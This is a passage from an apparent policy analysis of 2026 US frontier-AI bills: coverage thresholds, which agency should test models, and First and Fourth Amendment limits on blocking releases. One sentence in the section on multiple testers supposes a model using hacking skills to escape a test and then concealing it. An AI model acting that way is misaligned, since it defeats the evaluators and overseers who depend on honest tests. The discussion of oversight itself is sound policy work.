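| Thune–Klobuchar | Only in a listed use | Only in a listed use | Only in a listed use | Only in a listed use |
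| Romney | Yes | No | Yes, on paper | Unclear |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Yes | Probably not | Yes, on paper | Yes, if the department asks |
| Warner's NSA bill | Depends on its abilities | Yes | Depends on its abilities | No duty before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, lowest tier | Probably not | Yes, on paper | Yes |

The start-up's obligations vary most from bill to bill. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it has the same duties as a company a thousand times its size and faces the same minimum fine of $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would require it only to file a report on each new model and give notice of serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the sponsors' June draft added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, which might have excluded the start-up.

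The distilled model is probably the most dangerous of the four, but the compute-based bills would not cover it. The Energy Department could try to count the computing the larger model used to write the training text, since S. 2938 defines computing power to include the resources used to "run" models. But that would not add enough to reach the threshold. If a 500-billion-parameter model wrote a trillion tokens of training text, at about two operations per parameter per token, it would add 10^24 operations, bringing the total to only 3.7 × 10^24. The department would also have to count the larger model's own training, and the bill does not clearly allow that.

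Whether the FRONTIER Act covers a small model made from a larger one could depend on how engineers made it. If they cut parts out of the larger model and retrained the rest, they modified "a preceding foundation model", so the larger model's training run counts. If they trained a new model on the larger one's answers, a method called distillation, that run probably does not count. The sponsors knew about distillation, because the bill's emergency orders extend to models trained substantially on a restricted model's outputs. They could have used similar wording in the definition of a frontier model.

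The foreign model fits three of the definitions, but an American court would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. It is harder to say how the bills would affect Americans who use the weights. Under S. 2938, a firm that "substantially modifies" the model becomes a developer, and the energy secretary could ask for training data that the firm has never seen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Chinese laboratory's computation might also count against an American firm that only briefly fine-tunes the model, because it is unclear whether the "original training run" must be the firm's own.

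Warner's bill puts its duties on a "provider", but its testing section doesn't define the term. A website that hosts the Chinese model's weights might count as a provider, and would then have to give the NSA 21 days of access to weights that the agency could already download. The Thune–Klobuchar bill handles this case better than its successors, because an American utility that ran its pumps with the Chinese model would have to certify the system regardless of who trained it.

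How each bill treats the internal model depends largely on small differences in wording. The FRONTIER Act covers models "made available or used" in commerce, and writing code for commercial products is almost certainly a use. The Romney bill requires the model to be "accessible to users in the United States". The company's engineers are arguably users, but the bill would still require evaluation only before deployment outside the company. Warner's definition covers the model if it is capable enough, but the company would not have to give access until a release is approaching.

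### Does compute still track danger?

No publicly known model had been trained with 10^26 operations when President Biden's executive order adopted that threshold in October 2023. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had passed it. That year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning predicted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 45 to 148 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those models will be well behind the best of their time, so the threshold will increasingly cover models that are not at the frontier.

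The threshold will also miss more systems that are dangerous. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that used 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in its main training run. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Taking the most common of its 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%.

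That last gain required no training. It came from computation at the time of use, which none of these thresholds counts. S. 2938 mentions running models in its definition of computing power, but its threshold is still based on the amount used in training. The gains may be smaller outside mathematics, but mathematics and hacking both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether the answer works.

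More compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model from earlier that year. OpenAI had apparently gained more from the later stages of training than from a bigger main run.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has also fallen quickly. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that it halves about every eight months, a figure MIRI also used in its comments on the Romney framework. If that rate held, a developer in October 2026 could match an October 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 4.4 × 10^24. The estimate is rough, but even at half that rate, the developer would need only about a fifth of the original computing power. Using a model has become cheaper too. Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the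 price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

In 2026 the executive branch mostly judged models by their abilities. Neither the cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 nor the June export controls on Anthropic's models depended on the number of operations used in training. According to Mills, those controls were the first the United States had applied directly to model weights.

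### The case for compute as a first filter

Compute still has the big advantage that a developer can calculate it before training begins, so the agency can arrange staff and secure computers months ahead. A developer also cannot lower the figure by testing carelessly, and an auditor can check it against records of how many chips ran and for how long.

The threshold of 10^26 operations in S. 2938 would exclude most of the industry. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time would need about 69 million hours to reach it. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, far beyond a university department's budget. Biometric Update describes the threshold as high enough to cover only frontier-class models. Companies may have to count their operations anyway, because the Future of Privacy Forum notes that recent state laws on frontier AI use the same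 figure.

Dangerous new abilities also tend to appear first in models with very large training budgets and reach smaller ones later. A compute threshold can therefore give the government early warning of a new ability, even if it does not cover the cheaper models that later gain it.

These are good arguments for using compute to decide which models to examine first, but not for examining only those models. Congress could cover any model above 10^26 operations, as well as any smaller model that exceeds a set score on a short hacking or biology test. None of the five bills in the table does this. The Romney bill combines compute with other conditions, but a model must meet all of them, which narrows the bill's coverage.

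### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

A capability trigger would cover the distilled model, but the company would have to test the model to find out whether the trigger applies. Warner's bill requires a company to give the NSA access to its model if the model is dangerously capable. The company does the first round of testing itself, so the companies that test least carefully are the most likely to conclude that they have no such duty.

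Even a careful company cannot be sure of a negative result, because a test score shows only the minimum a model can do. King & Spalding advises companies to be ready to document how they decided whether a model was covered. Such a record would help an honest company defend its decision, but it would not make up for weak tests.

The problem is less serious for the biggest developers, which already run such tests before a release, than for a small firm that adapts a published model and has no specialists in biological weapons. A free screening test would help. The board in Warner's bill could publish one that takes a day to run, and require full access only for models that score near or above a set level.

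A model that falls outside the definition at release could also come under it later, because the board must reassess its evaluations periodically. S. 5061 requires companies to give access 21 days before a model enters the market, but it does not explain what a company should do about a model that is already on the market.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own required safeguards. The scale is modeled on the biosafety system, in which laboratories that handle deadlier microbes need stronger protections. It would avoid treating a model just above a threshold like one far above it. But biologists usually know how deadly a microbe is before they choose a laboratory, whereas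 someone would have to test each AI model to find its level. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale, which is very little time given that, by the paper's own account, AI has no comparable way to identify when a model becomes dangerous.

### Using the company's size

Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, the critic of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate large AI companies instead of individual models. They suggested using a company's spending on AI research and development to decide whether the law covers it.

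A spending threshold captures much of what a compute threshold misses, including reinforcement learning, distillation and failed experiments, because these all cost money and appear in a company's accounts. Some risks also come from the company as a whole, such as poor security around its model weights or careless use of models by its own staff. A rule that covers companies can address these risks without tying them to a particular model.

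A spending threshold can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. The firm behind the distilled model might have 20 employees, and neither a spending threshold nor a compute threshold would cover it.

The FRONTIER Act uses company size only to add duties for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. Even a very large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it could leave out a small distilled model from the same laboratory. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill has three categories of developer where the June draft had two. The top tier's revenue threshold in the July bill is $5 billion over 36 months. That averages about $1.67 billion a year, more than three times the $500 million in annual revenue that Roll Call reported for large developers in the June draft. The middle tier's $50 million, also over 36 months,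 averages less than $17 million a year, so for most companies the $1 billion spending test will decide whether they belong in that tier.

The spending figure includes security and evaluation, so hiring more safety testers would move a company closer to the next tier. This creates a strange incentive not to hire them, though a small one, since testers cost little compared with chips.

The definition of an affiliate has a more serious flaw. The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, presumably to stop a large company from hiding its laboratory in a small subsidiary. But it defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary", while ordinary definitions also include direct control. Under a literal reading, a parent that owned its laboratory directly would not be an affiliate, and the laboratory might stay in the lowest tier if it had little revenue of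 its own. The sponsors surely did not intend this and could fix it by adding "directly or".

### Who could move the line

Three of the bills would make it hard or impossible to lower the compute threshold without a new law. The Senate text of the Romney bill would have the commerce secretary base recommendations on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, but Congress could ignore the recommendations. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary write an entirely new definition, possibly based on models' abilities, but Congress would have to approve it. The Energy Department's oversight plan would also have to propose ways to keep up with improvements in algorithms, so the sponsors evidently expected their threshold to go out of date.

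The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the under secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. Any change takes at least 180 days to come into force. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the aim is to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

The bill's instructions conflict with that aim. The under secretary must take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account and set a compute threshold that covers only the risky models. More efficient algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But an under secretary who found that models at 10^25 operations had become dangerous could not lower it to cover them.

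Without this restriction, an official could lower the threshold far enough to bring thousands of small companies under the law, which Congress might not have agreed to. But Congress could set a floor instead. For example, it could let the under secretary choose any figure above 10^25 and require a new law to go lower.

Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would keep the agency's workload steady. But dangerous models that fell below the threshold as it rose would be no safer than before.

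Warner's board could respond fastest because it could change its tests without a formal rule or a vote in Congress, although its findings might not bind companies. Obernolte's bill to codify CAISI also lets the agency decide which systems to cover based on what they can do. Congress can delegate that power more easily when testing is voluntary, because changing the definition doesn't impose a duty on any company.

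## Which agency should do the testing

The bills differ on who should examine a covered model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill assigns the job to the Energy Department, Warner's July bill and Gottheimer's assign it to the NSA, and the Romney bill would have created a new office in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on licensed private bodies, and some older proposals would set up an independent commission.

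No candidate agency has all the qualities desirable in a tester. The tester needs staff who can find out what a frontier model can do, and classified knowledge to check the model's answers against. It should be independent of both the AI companies and the White House. Experience as a regulator and the freedom to publish its findings would also help.

| | Technical staff | Classified knowledge and facilities | Independence | Experience as a regulator | Openness |
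|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Many scientists, but no large team for testing commercial models | Best on nuclear weapons | Works with AI companies; secretary serves the president | Some, such as appliance efficiency rules | Mixed |
| CAISI | Expert but few | Borrows from other agencies | Weak against the White House | None, though Commerce enforces export controls | Publishes on Chinese models |
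| NSA | Strong on hacking | Best on cyber | Far from industry, but part of the Defense Department | Very little | Worst |
| New independent regulator | None at first | None at first | Best on paper | None at first | Congress could require it |
| Licensed private bodies | Can pay market salaries | Usually little | Depends on who chooses and pays them | None | Depends on the licence |

### CAISI has the experience but not the money

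CAISI has tested more frontier models than any other candidate agency, as far as is publicly known. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements it signed that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. But there are few of them. The centre has about $15 million for 2026, including $10 million from Congress and part of a loan from a government technology fund. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year.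 At that rate, the budget would cover about 43 people, with nothing left for computers.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos showed how good models had become at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. The comparison is embarrassing for the United States, where the companies are based, though it may understate CAISI's work, since CAISI can report problems to developers privately.

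More money would not give CAISI more influence over decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, yet Transformer reports that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The White House had already removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

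A statute would help with some of this. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, recommends that Congress authorise the centre so that its mission survives political turnover. But the power to punish companies would fit badly with NIST, which has no tradition of enforcement. A letter from House members on CAISI's budget, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), praises NIST as "a trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards, a reputation it might lose if it also punished companies. This is a good reason to put enforcement in another part of Commerce, as the FRONTIER Act does. Obernolte's bill to codify CAISI would also have the department study moving the centre out of NIST.

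### What the Energy Department knows about weapons

The Energy Department has far more people and equipment. Its 17 national laboratories employed more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers in 2024, according to the findings in that year's Department of Energy AI Act. The department spends roughly $50 billion a year, about half of it on nuclear weapons and related security work. One of its supercomputers, El Capitan in California, can perform more than 10^18 operations a second and simulates nuclear explosions so that the United States does not need to conduct real ones.

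The Department of Energy's weapons designers are a stronger reason to choose it than its supercomputers. Testing a model takes much less computing than training one, and IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI puts computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. The designers are much harder to replace. If a model produces instructions for shaping a plutonium core, a computer scientist at CAISI cannot tell whether they would work, and the people who can tell are not allowed to discuss it outside a classified room.

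That expertise covers only some of the risks. A physicist who can spot a correct bomb design has no special insight into whether a model is deceiving its developer. Few of the 40,000 work on testing commercial AI, and S. 2938 provides no money for a team that does. Energy would probably have to hire from the same small group of specialists as CAISI, or take CAISI's staff. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving all of CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State department.

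### What the NSA has done since June

The NSA is the obvious agency to test AI models' hacking abilities. Its staff break into foreign networks and, unlike commercial testers, know about attacks that nobody has made public. Its budget and headcount are secret, so nobody outside government can say how much of either it has set aside for AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing money and leaves unclear what resources the new testing process will have.

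The White House would not disclose who had seen the voluntary framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many models the agency had tested, or whether it had designated any as a covered frontier model.

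The NSA is less suited to testing for biological and chemical risks, and it has almost no experience regulating private companies. It also has a conflict of interest that the other candidates lack, because an official who learned of an unknown software flaw during a test might prefer to exploit it rather than report it.

### Secrecy and public trust

Some secrecy is necessary because foreign intelligence services could use a published hacking benchmark to work out which attacks the government can detect, and developers could train their models to do well on the test. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, accepts the need for some secrecy but opposes giving the NSA the leading role. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Hickok compares the order with drug approvals and car safety, where published criteria and records let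 courts and independent experts check the government's work. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments would trust an American spy agency to certify the AI they buy.

Outsiders have already challenged the secrecy. By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

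CAISI was the open alternative to the NSA until June, when the administration told it to stop publishing its model assessments. At least one Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, objected. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" but wanted the two agencies to work together and CAISI to publish where possible. The Associated Press reported in November (via ABC News) that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

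NIST's recent publications include an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published another, on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). But NIST lists no assessment of an American model since June. The public can therefore read recent government assessments of Chinese models, but not of the models most Americans use.

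The assessments of Chinese models also show that an agency can publish its findings without revealing much sensitive information. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that a new model from Moonshot AI was significantly worse at hacking than the leading models, and it did so without disclosing a working exploit. A law could require the agency to publish a similar short finding for each American model while keeping the test questions secret.

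### Promoting an industry and policing it

Transformer's sources say that some lawmakers want to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. The centre's own duties can conflict in the same way. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists testing American models for dangerous abilities alongside guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Officials who argue abroad that American models need no more regulation may be reluctant to announce that one of those models is dangerous.

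Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage private companies to build reactors and also license those reactors as safe. Critics complained that it put promoting reactors ahead of safety. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

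The Energy Department therefore descends from the side that promoted nuclear power, and it now promotes AI too. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the Genesis Mission, which brings the department's laboratories together with industry and 15 federal agencies to use AI in science. Moving AI testing from Commerce to Energy would move it from one agency that promotes AI to another. This objection is weaker against S. 2938 than against a licensing law, because the bill gives the department no power to approve a model.

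The 1974 split of the Atomic Energy Commission is an imperfect precedent for AI. The commission had a large regulatory staff to hand over to the NRC, but splitting CAISI would leave two offices, each too small to do its job. A reactor also takes years to build, so a slow licence matters less for a reactor than for an AI model that competitors may overtake in months. Still, the NRC makes its own decisions while paying the Energy Department's laboratories for much of its technical research, and an AI regulator could do the same.

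In another law that took effect in 1975, Congress moved the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department so that it could criticise the department freely. The board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order any, so it depends on publishing its findings. A CAISI without enforcement powers is in the same position, so the June restriction does it more damage than it would do to a regulator that could issue orders. A tester that finds a danger before release also has more trouble persuading people than the board does, because the harm has not happened yet, whereas the board investigates crashes the public already knows about.

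### A new regulator or private testers

In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal called for an independent licensing body. So did Sam Altman, who told a Senate hearing in May of that year that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont proposed a five-member commission that would have overseen digital platforms and AI. None of these proposals has come close to passing.

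An independent commission would have no duty to promote AI, and its members could serve fixed terms and come from both parties, as those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) do. But these rules protect commissioners from the White House less than Congress intended when it created the NRC in 1974. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A new commission would also start without staff, secure rooms or agreements with developers, and would probably need at least a year before it could test competently.

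Private bodies could start sooner and match the salaries AI companies pay. But they depend on their clients, which worries critics of the FRONTIER Act, and they lack people with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as outside assessors, which would also address both weaknesses of private bodies. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers. They do rely on the Defense Department, so they are better protection against industry influence than against government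 influence. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

### One tester or several

Cantwell's committee aide suggested to Roll Call that government and outside experts divide the tests, because specialists give better answers on their own subjects. IFP likewise expects CAISI to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Department of Energy or Homeland Security.

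If each specialist agency had its own legal power over the developer, the company would face several deadlines and several demands for its model weights, which would increase the risk of theft. Some dangers would also go unchecked because they span more than one agency's specialty. For example, a model might use its hacking skills to get out of a test and then hide what it had done, and a cyber team that checked only for hacking could miss the model's ability to conceal its actions.

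CAISI already convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, and other agencies' evaluators can join its tests. Congress could build on this by having one civilian office receive the model, bring in the laboratories and the NSA for tests in their fields, and issue a single finding with a public summary. The office could begin in Commerce, outside NIST, with a Senate-confirmed head and a budget closer to $84 million than $20 million. It would be less independent than a commission but could start work sooner. If Congress later wants licences, it should give more weight to the 1974 precedent and move the decision out of Commerce.

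### How the agency affects the committee

The choice of agency also determines which members of Congress will oversee the work. Obernolte's CAISI bill went to the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. A bill centred on the NSA could go to the intelligence committees, where Warner and Gottheimer both hold senior posts. Members usually prefer to give new work to agencies they already oversee, because that keeps the work under their control.

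The Senate normally refers a bill to the committee responsible for its main subject, whichever agency the bill names. S. 2938 names the Energy Department but went to the Commerce Committee, presumably because it would mainly regulate a commercial technology. The Manchin–Murkowski bill of 2024 also named the department, but it dealt with the department's own research and went to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which Manchin chaired.

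The House can send one bill to several committees. A bill that only funds voluntary testing at NIST may need just the Science Committee, while one that also puts duties on companies would probably also go to Energy and Commerce, which handles most business regulation. This gives voluntary bills a procedural advantage. To avoid Cruz's committee, Hawley and Blumenthal would probably have had to turn S. 2938 into a research programme and drop the ban on deployment that makes testing compulsory.

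## Blocking release on the result of a test: the bills and the Constitution

Developers will want to know whether a bad test result can stop a release, whichever agency runs the tests. The table lists bills roughly from the weakest duty to the strongest and omits those that keep testing voluntary.

| Bill | Kind of duty | Who decides on release | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar (2023) | Certify | Developer, but Commerce can ban a system after an intentional violation | Federal courts |
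| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Give access | Developer, once it has cooperated | Federal courts |
| Warner's NSA bill (July 2026) | Give access | Developer, after 21 days | Seven days to cure before any lawsuit |
| American AI Security Act (September 2026) | Give access | Apparently the developer | Federal courts |
| Warner's board bill (September 2026) | Give access and follow standards | Developer, within the board's standards | Federal courts |
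| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Be assessed (largest developers) | Developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Hearing before the secretary, then a federal court in Washington |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar plan (September 2026) | Take reasonable care, with a veto | Government or a judge (unsettled) | Federal courts |
| Romney (2024) | Be assessed, with a veto | Under secretary of commerce | Commerce secretary, then federal courts |
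| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Be assessed, with a veto | Commerce secretary | Federal courts |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Approval before release | New regulator in Commerce | Federal courts |

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can challenge a final agency decision in federal court unless another law rules that out, so most bills don't need their own judicial review clause.

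The SAFE AI Act draft would require models to meet government safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the government would have to declare an emergency to stop a model that failed a test that year.

No court has ruled on any of these bills, because none has become law. The constitutional rules below are mostly settled, but most claims about how courts would apply them to AI are predictions.

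### Are weights and outputs speech?

The main free-speech argument against requiring approval has three premises:

1. Publishing a model's weights, or letting people read what the model writes, is speech.
2. A law that forbids speech until an official approves it is a prior restraint.
3. The First Amendment almost never permits a prior restraint.

If all three claims are true, the MONITOR Act has a serious constitutional problem. The second and third are well established, so most of the argument is about the first.

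The closest precedent on weights is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that source code (the form of a program that people write and read) is expression and that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint.

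*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The panel had also left open whether object code, the machine-readable version of a program, is speech. Weights look more like object code than source code, because people don't read them to learn what a developer thinks, although researchers do study them to learn how models work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but let the government restrict a program that unlocked DVDs because of what the program did.

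Developers have a better case that a model's outputs are speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. That principle could easily cover a model's answer to a chemistry question if it covers prescribing records.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts. The majority did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions about posts to an AI tool. A developer that trains its model to follow written principles can reasonably claim those principles as its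 own message, but it would have a harder time claiming the same of a nerve gas recipe that the model produced despite being trained to refuse.

The lower courts have not resolved whether AI output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*, so no appeals court reviewed the point. The article favors the view that a language model cannot speak because its output "is not grounded in communicative intent". Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the output is speech and that the alternative, letting the government decide what AI may say, is clearly worse.

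The lack of a human speaker may matter less than this dispute implies, because the First Amendment also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on recipients' rights to strike down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wants to read a model's output could make a similar argument.

Several cases from 2026 could clarify the law:

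- In August a federal court in San Jose refused to block California's SB 976, a law on social media feeds for children. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) complains that the ruling protects a company's decision to remove a post but not its decision to recommend one.
- In July Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A company that calls a model's output its own speech may find it harder to deny responsibility for such statements.
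- A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).
- Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts, include one that condemns the apps but calls the ban far too broad.

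The Minnesota case is the most relevant to the federal bills because it concerns a ban on a technology based on what it can do. The two damages suits are about who should pay after a harm, and a court could let them proceed without deciding whether the government may stop a release.

### Review before release as a prior restraint

If a court accepts that releasing a model is speech, the government would have to explain why it cannot wait and punish the harm afterwards. In 1971 the government failed to persuade the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But the Supreme Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships, so the rule against blocking publication in advance has exceptions for grave dangers.

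A court might let the government block publication of instructions for building a weapon. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. But the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, and no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The procedure for blocking a release also matters. American states and cities once had boards that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a board that wanted to block a film to go to court quickly, prove its case there, and delay the film only briefly in the meantime.

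The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do not meet that standard. They can restrict a model for up to 45 days before any ordinary court review, and the developer, not the government, must then bring the case and prove it. The bill preserves court jurisdiction over claims that the section, or the secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that a particular order violated free speech. The sponsors should add that claim, although a judge would probably allow it anyway because the Supreme Court requires very clear wording before it will read a law as barring constitutional claims.

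*Freedman* gives a constitutional reason to prefer the approach that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed, in which a court decides whether to block a release. A release ban would be much easier to defend if the government had to persuade a judge within days.

The government's best reply is that *Freedman* does not apply because testing concerns abilities, not opinions. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system that applies regardless of what people say does not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, though it still needs clear standards and access to a court. The reply works better for cyber tests than for biological ones, because whether an exploit breaks into a computer does not depend on the ideas it expresses, while a test of whether a model explains how to make a virus more contagious depends on what the text says.

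The government would also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data as justification. That concern was unrelated to the content of the videos, so the case offers less support for blocking a model because of its answers.

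The MONITOR Act is the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because a developer needs permission even for a harmless model. S. 2938 is also vulnerable, because it bans deployment until the developer cooperates and it sets no deadline for the Energy Department. A court would probably uphold a short, well-explained ban on a model that substantially helped people build mass-casualty weapons. It is much harder to predict how a court would rule on a general licence requirement for published weights.

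The FRONTIER Act's hearing may be imperfect, but it would give developers more protection than they now have under export law. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on court review. Bullock objects that the export controls of June 2026 amounted to a licensing regime and gave Anthropic no due process.

### Making a company describe its own risks

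A law can also violate the First Amendment by making someone speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require a business to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much less likely to uphold a law that makes a company take a position on a disputed subject.

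The Ninth Circuit applied that distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar material. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. In another case that year, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a requirement that companies prepare reports for state officials, because the companies had to judge which content might harm children. A reporting requirement may therefore be unconstitutional even if the reports are kept confidential.

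The FRONTIER Act is the most vulnerable to these rulings because it requires the most public reporting. Some items are safe, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. But a developer must also publish the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk, and a statement that a model poses little risk is partly an opinion. The bill forbids a developer to "convey a false impression" on any required subject, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

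The government can answer that these reports concern weapons and accidents, while California asked about politically divisive speech. The government can also ask for facts, which would be a good way to write the rules. "The model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks" is factual even if people disagree about its importance.

Stricter reporting rules make the constitutional problem harder. Bullock writes that xAI complies with California's frontier AI law by publishing a cursory framework in general terms. A law that companies can satisfy this way compels little speech. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make the frameworks more useful but give a reluctant company stronger grounds for a constitutional challenge.

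### Demands for weights and training data

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The government can demand business records without a warrant, but the company must normally have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it can be penalized for refusing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule because it let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot without giving hotel owners that chance.

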